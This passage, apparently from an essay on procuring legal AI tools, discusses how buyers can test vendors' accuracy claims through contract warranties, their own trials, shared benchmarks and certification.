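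Under English law, a seller can also exclude liability for careless but non-fraudulent statements only if the exclusion is reasonable. A court is more likely to accept an exclusion agreed between two large companies with lawyers than one in standard terms signed by a small practice.

These clauses bind the buyer and the seller, but not the FTC or a state attorney general, who can still challenge the advertisement. Any money they recover might reach the firm much later, or not at all, so the firm is better off getting the 99% figure written into the contract before it signs. If the seller refuses, that is a reason to doubt the figure.

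### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer should first ask for a written definition of an error. A firm that needs citations to support the sentences they follow should not accept a figure based only on whether the cited cases exist. The definition should also cover refusals.

The buyer should ask for the full test report, including the counts, the date and the version of the underlying model. If the test questions are secret, the buyer could inspect some of them under a confidentiality agreement. A seller that has a percentage but no report probably has little to support that figure.

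A trial on the buyer's own material is more valuable than either document. It should also test the underlying model without the tool, using the same documents where possible. If the seller won't name the model, the buyer can compare the tool with the best general chatbot it could use instead, which is probably the more useful comparison anyway.

A small trial can easily mislead. Suppose a firm tests a tool and the plain model on 200 of its past questions, and the tool gets 12 wrong while the model gets 20 wrong. That looks like a 40% reduction in errors. If both systems got the same six questions wrong, the comparison rests on the 20 questions that only one of them got wrong (six for the tool and 14 for the model). Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The result favours the tool, but not strongly enough to justify a large contract or less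 checking.

The contract should require notice, perhaps 30 days, before the seller changes the underlying model. It should also let the buyer repeat its test and leave without a penalty if the results get worse. Sellers may object that they update their products constantly and that developers retire old models on their own schedule. A reasonable compromise is advance notice of a new model and a regular log of smaller changes.

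Buyers should also insist on being able to export a record of each question and answer. The judge in *Hill* already requires people who use AI tools to keep records, such as their prompts, that show they followed his rules. The same record would help a firm show what went wrong if it had to make a claim against the seller.

An accuracy warranty needs a way to measure a breach. The seller could promise that no more than 2% of linked citations will fail to support the sentence they follow, and the parties could check 200 random citations each quarter. Chance alone would sometimes produce more than four failures, so the contract could count nine or more as a breach. A tool with a true failure rate of 2% would reach nine in only about one quarter in 50. A tool with a true failure rate of 5% would reach it in about two quarters out of three, so it would probably breach the warranty within a few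 quarters.

The contract must also set out the remedies for a breach of the accuracy warranty. A refund for the quarter and a right to cancel are realistic. A seller is much less likely to accept unlimited liability for lost lawsuits, and a small one couldn't pay. The buyer could ask for a higher liability cap for these breaches, say three years' fees, but would still need its own insurance for larger losses.

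### Can small buyers afford this?

A large hospital group or law firm can negotiate these terms, but a sole practitioner usually has to accept the seller's standard contract. The trial of 200 questions produces 400 answers, and grading them at five minutes each takes about 33 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs about $5,000, which is too much to spend evaluating a $10 prompt layer.

A small buyer is better off doing its own checks. If a brief has 20 citations, opening each one takes about 100 minutes at five minutes each, and the lawyer has to do it anyway. Noting which citations are wrong takes almost no extra time and, after a few months, gives the lawyer a rough error rate for the tool.

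*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that let anyone compare AI's legal work with real court records. They are especially useful for people representing themselves, who make up most of Charlotin's cases and often can't get a lawyer. But Hicks warns that AI also makes arguments that subtly hurt the client, and confirming that a case exists will not reveal those.

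Small buyers could also share the cost. If 50 members of a local bar association each paid $100, they could fund the $5,000 trial and test the tool with questions about the kinds of case they handle. They would have to repeat the trial after each major change to the tool, but $100 is less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time at that rate.

### Shared benchmarks and certificates

After the Stanford study appeared in 2024, Daniel Ho, a law professor who worked on it, called for public benchmarks that would test every legal AI product in the same way. He pointed to NIST's tests of facial recognition software, which he said had kept sellers more honest, and the IntelliVision case supports his view. Lerner, a columnist at Law360 (owned by LexisNexis's parent group), set out several ways to organise such benchmarks.

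Money is the main obstacle. Ho acknowledged that a legal version of NIST's programme would need a lot of resources, and he thought academics should not have to pay to check companies' claims. Access is another obstacle, because legal publishers charge high subscription fees and can refuse researchers access to a product, as Thomson Reuters did at first. Ho therefore wanted law firms to use their purchasing power to demand public tests. A few large firms acting together could probably achieve more than professors could, because a seller that refused them would lose business.

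Buyers also have to trust whoever runs the test. Greg Lambert, who had criticised the first version of the Stanford study, told Lerner that it might have damaged confidence in academic testing. He suggested law school programmes with more practical experience of legal technology. Law librarians from Harvard, Ohio State and the University of Oklahoma proposed designing tests around real research tasks. Librarians seem a good choice because they know the products and don't sell them, although their employers are often the sellers' customers.

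A benchmark needs constant maintenance. Sellers and developers can train on public questions, but if the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair. The organisers could use new secret questions in each round and publish them afterwards, but they would have to pay experts to write and grade each set. The Legal AI World blog, quoted on LLRX, calls for independent tests with methods registered in advance and regular updates as the products improve. Sellers also shouldn't be able to withdraw poor scores, as they could in the Vals AI test.

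Certification would go further by giving approved products a mark. In 2024, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test health AI for hospitals that could not test it themselves. Critics worried that large hospital systems and technology companies would dominate the laboratories and that the fees would shut out start-ups. A hospital would still need a trial on its own cases, though perhaps a smaller one.

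A certificate could also encourage the over-reliance it is meant to prevent, because staff who see an official mark may check the tool's answers even less than staff who have seen only an advertisement. The seller may also replace the underlying model a month after the test. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the measured error rate, the kinds of question tested and the model version, and expired when the model changed. Buyers could then decide how much checking their own work still needs.
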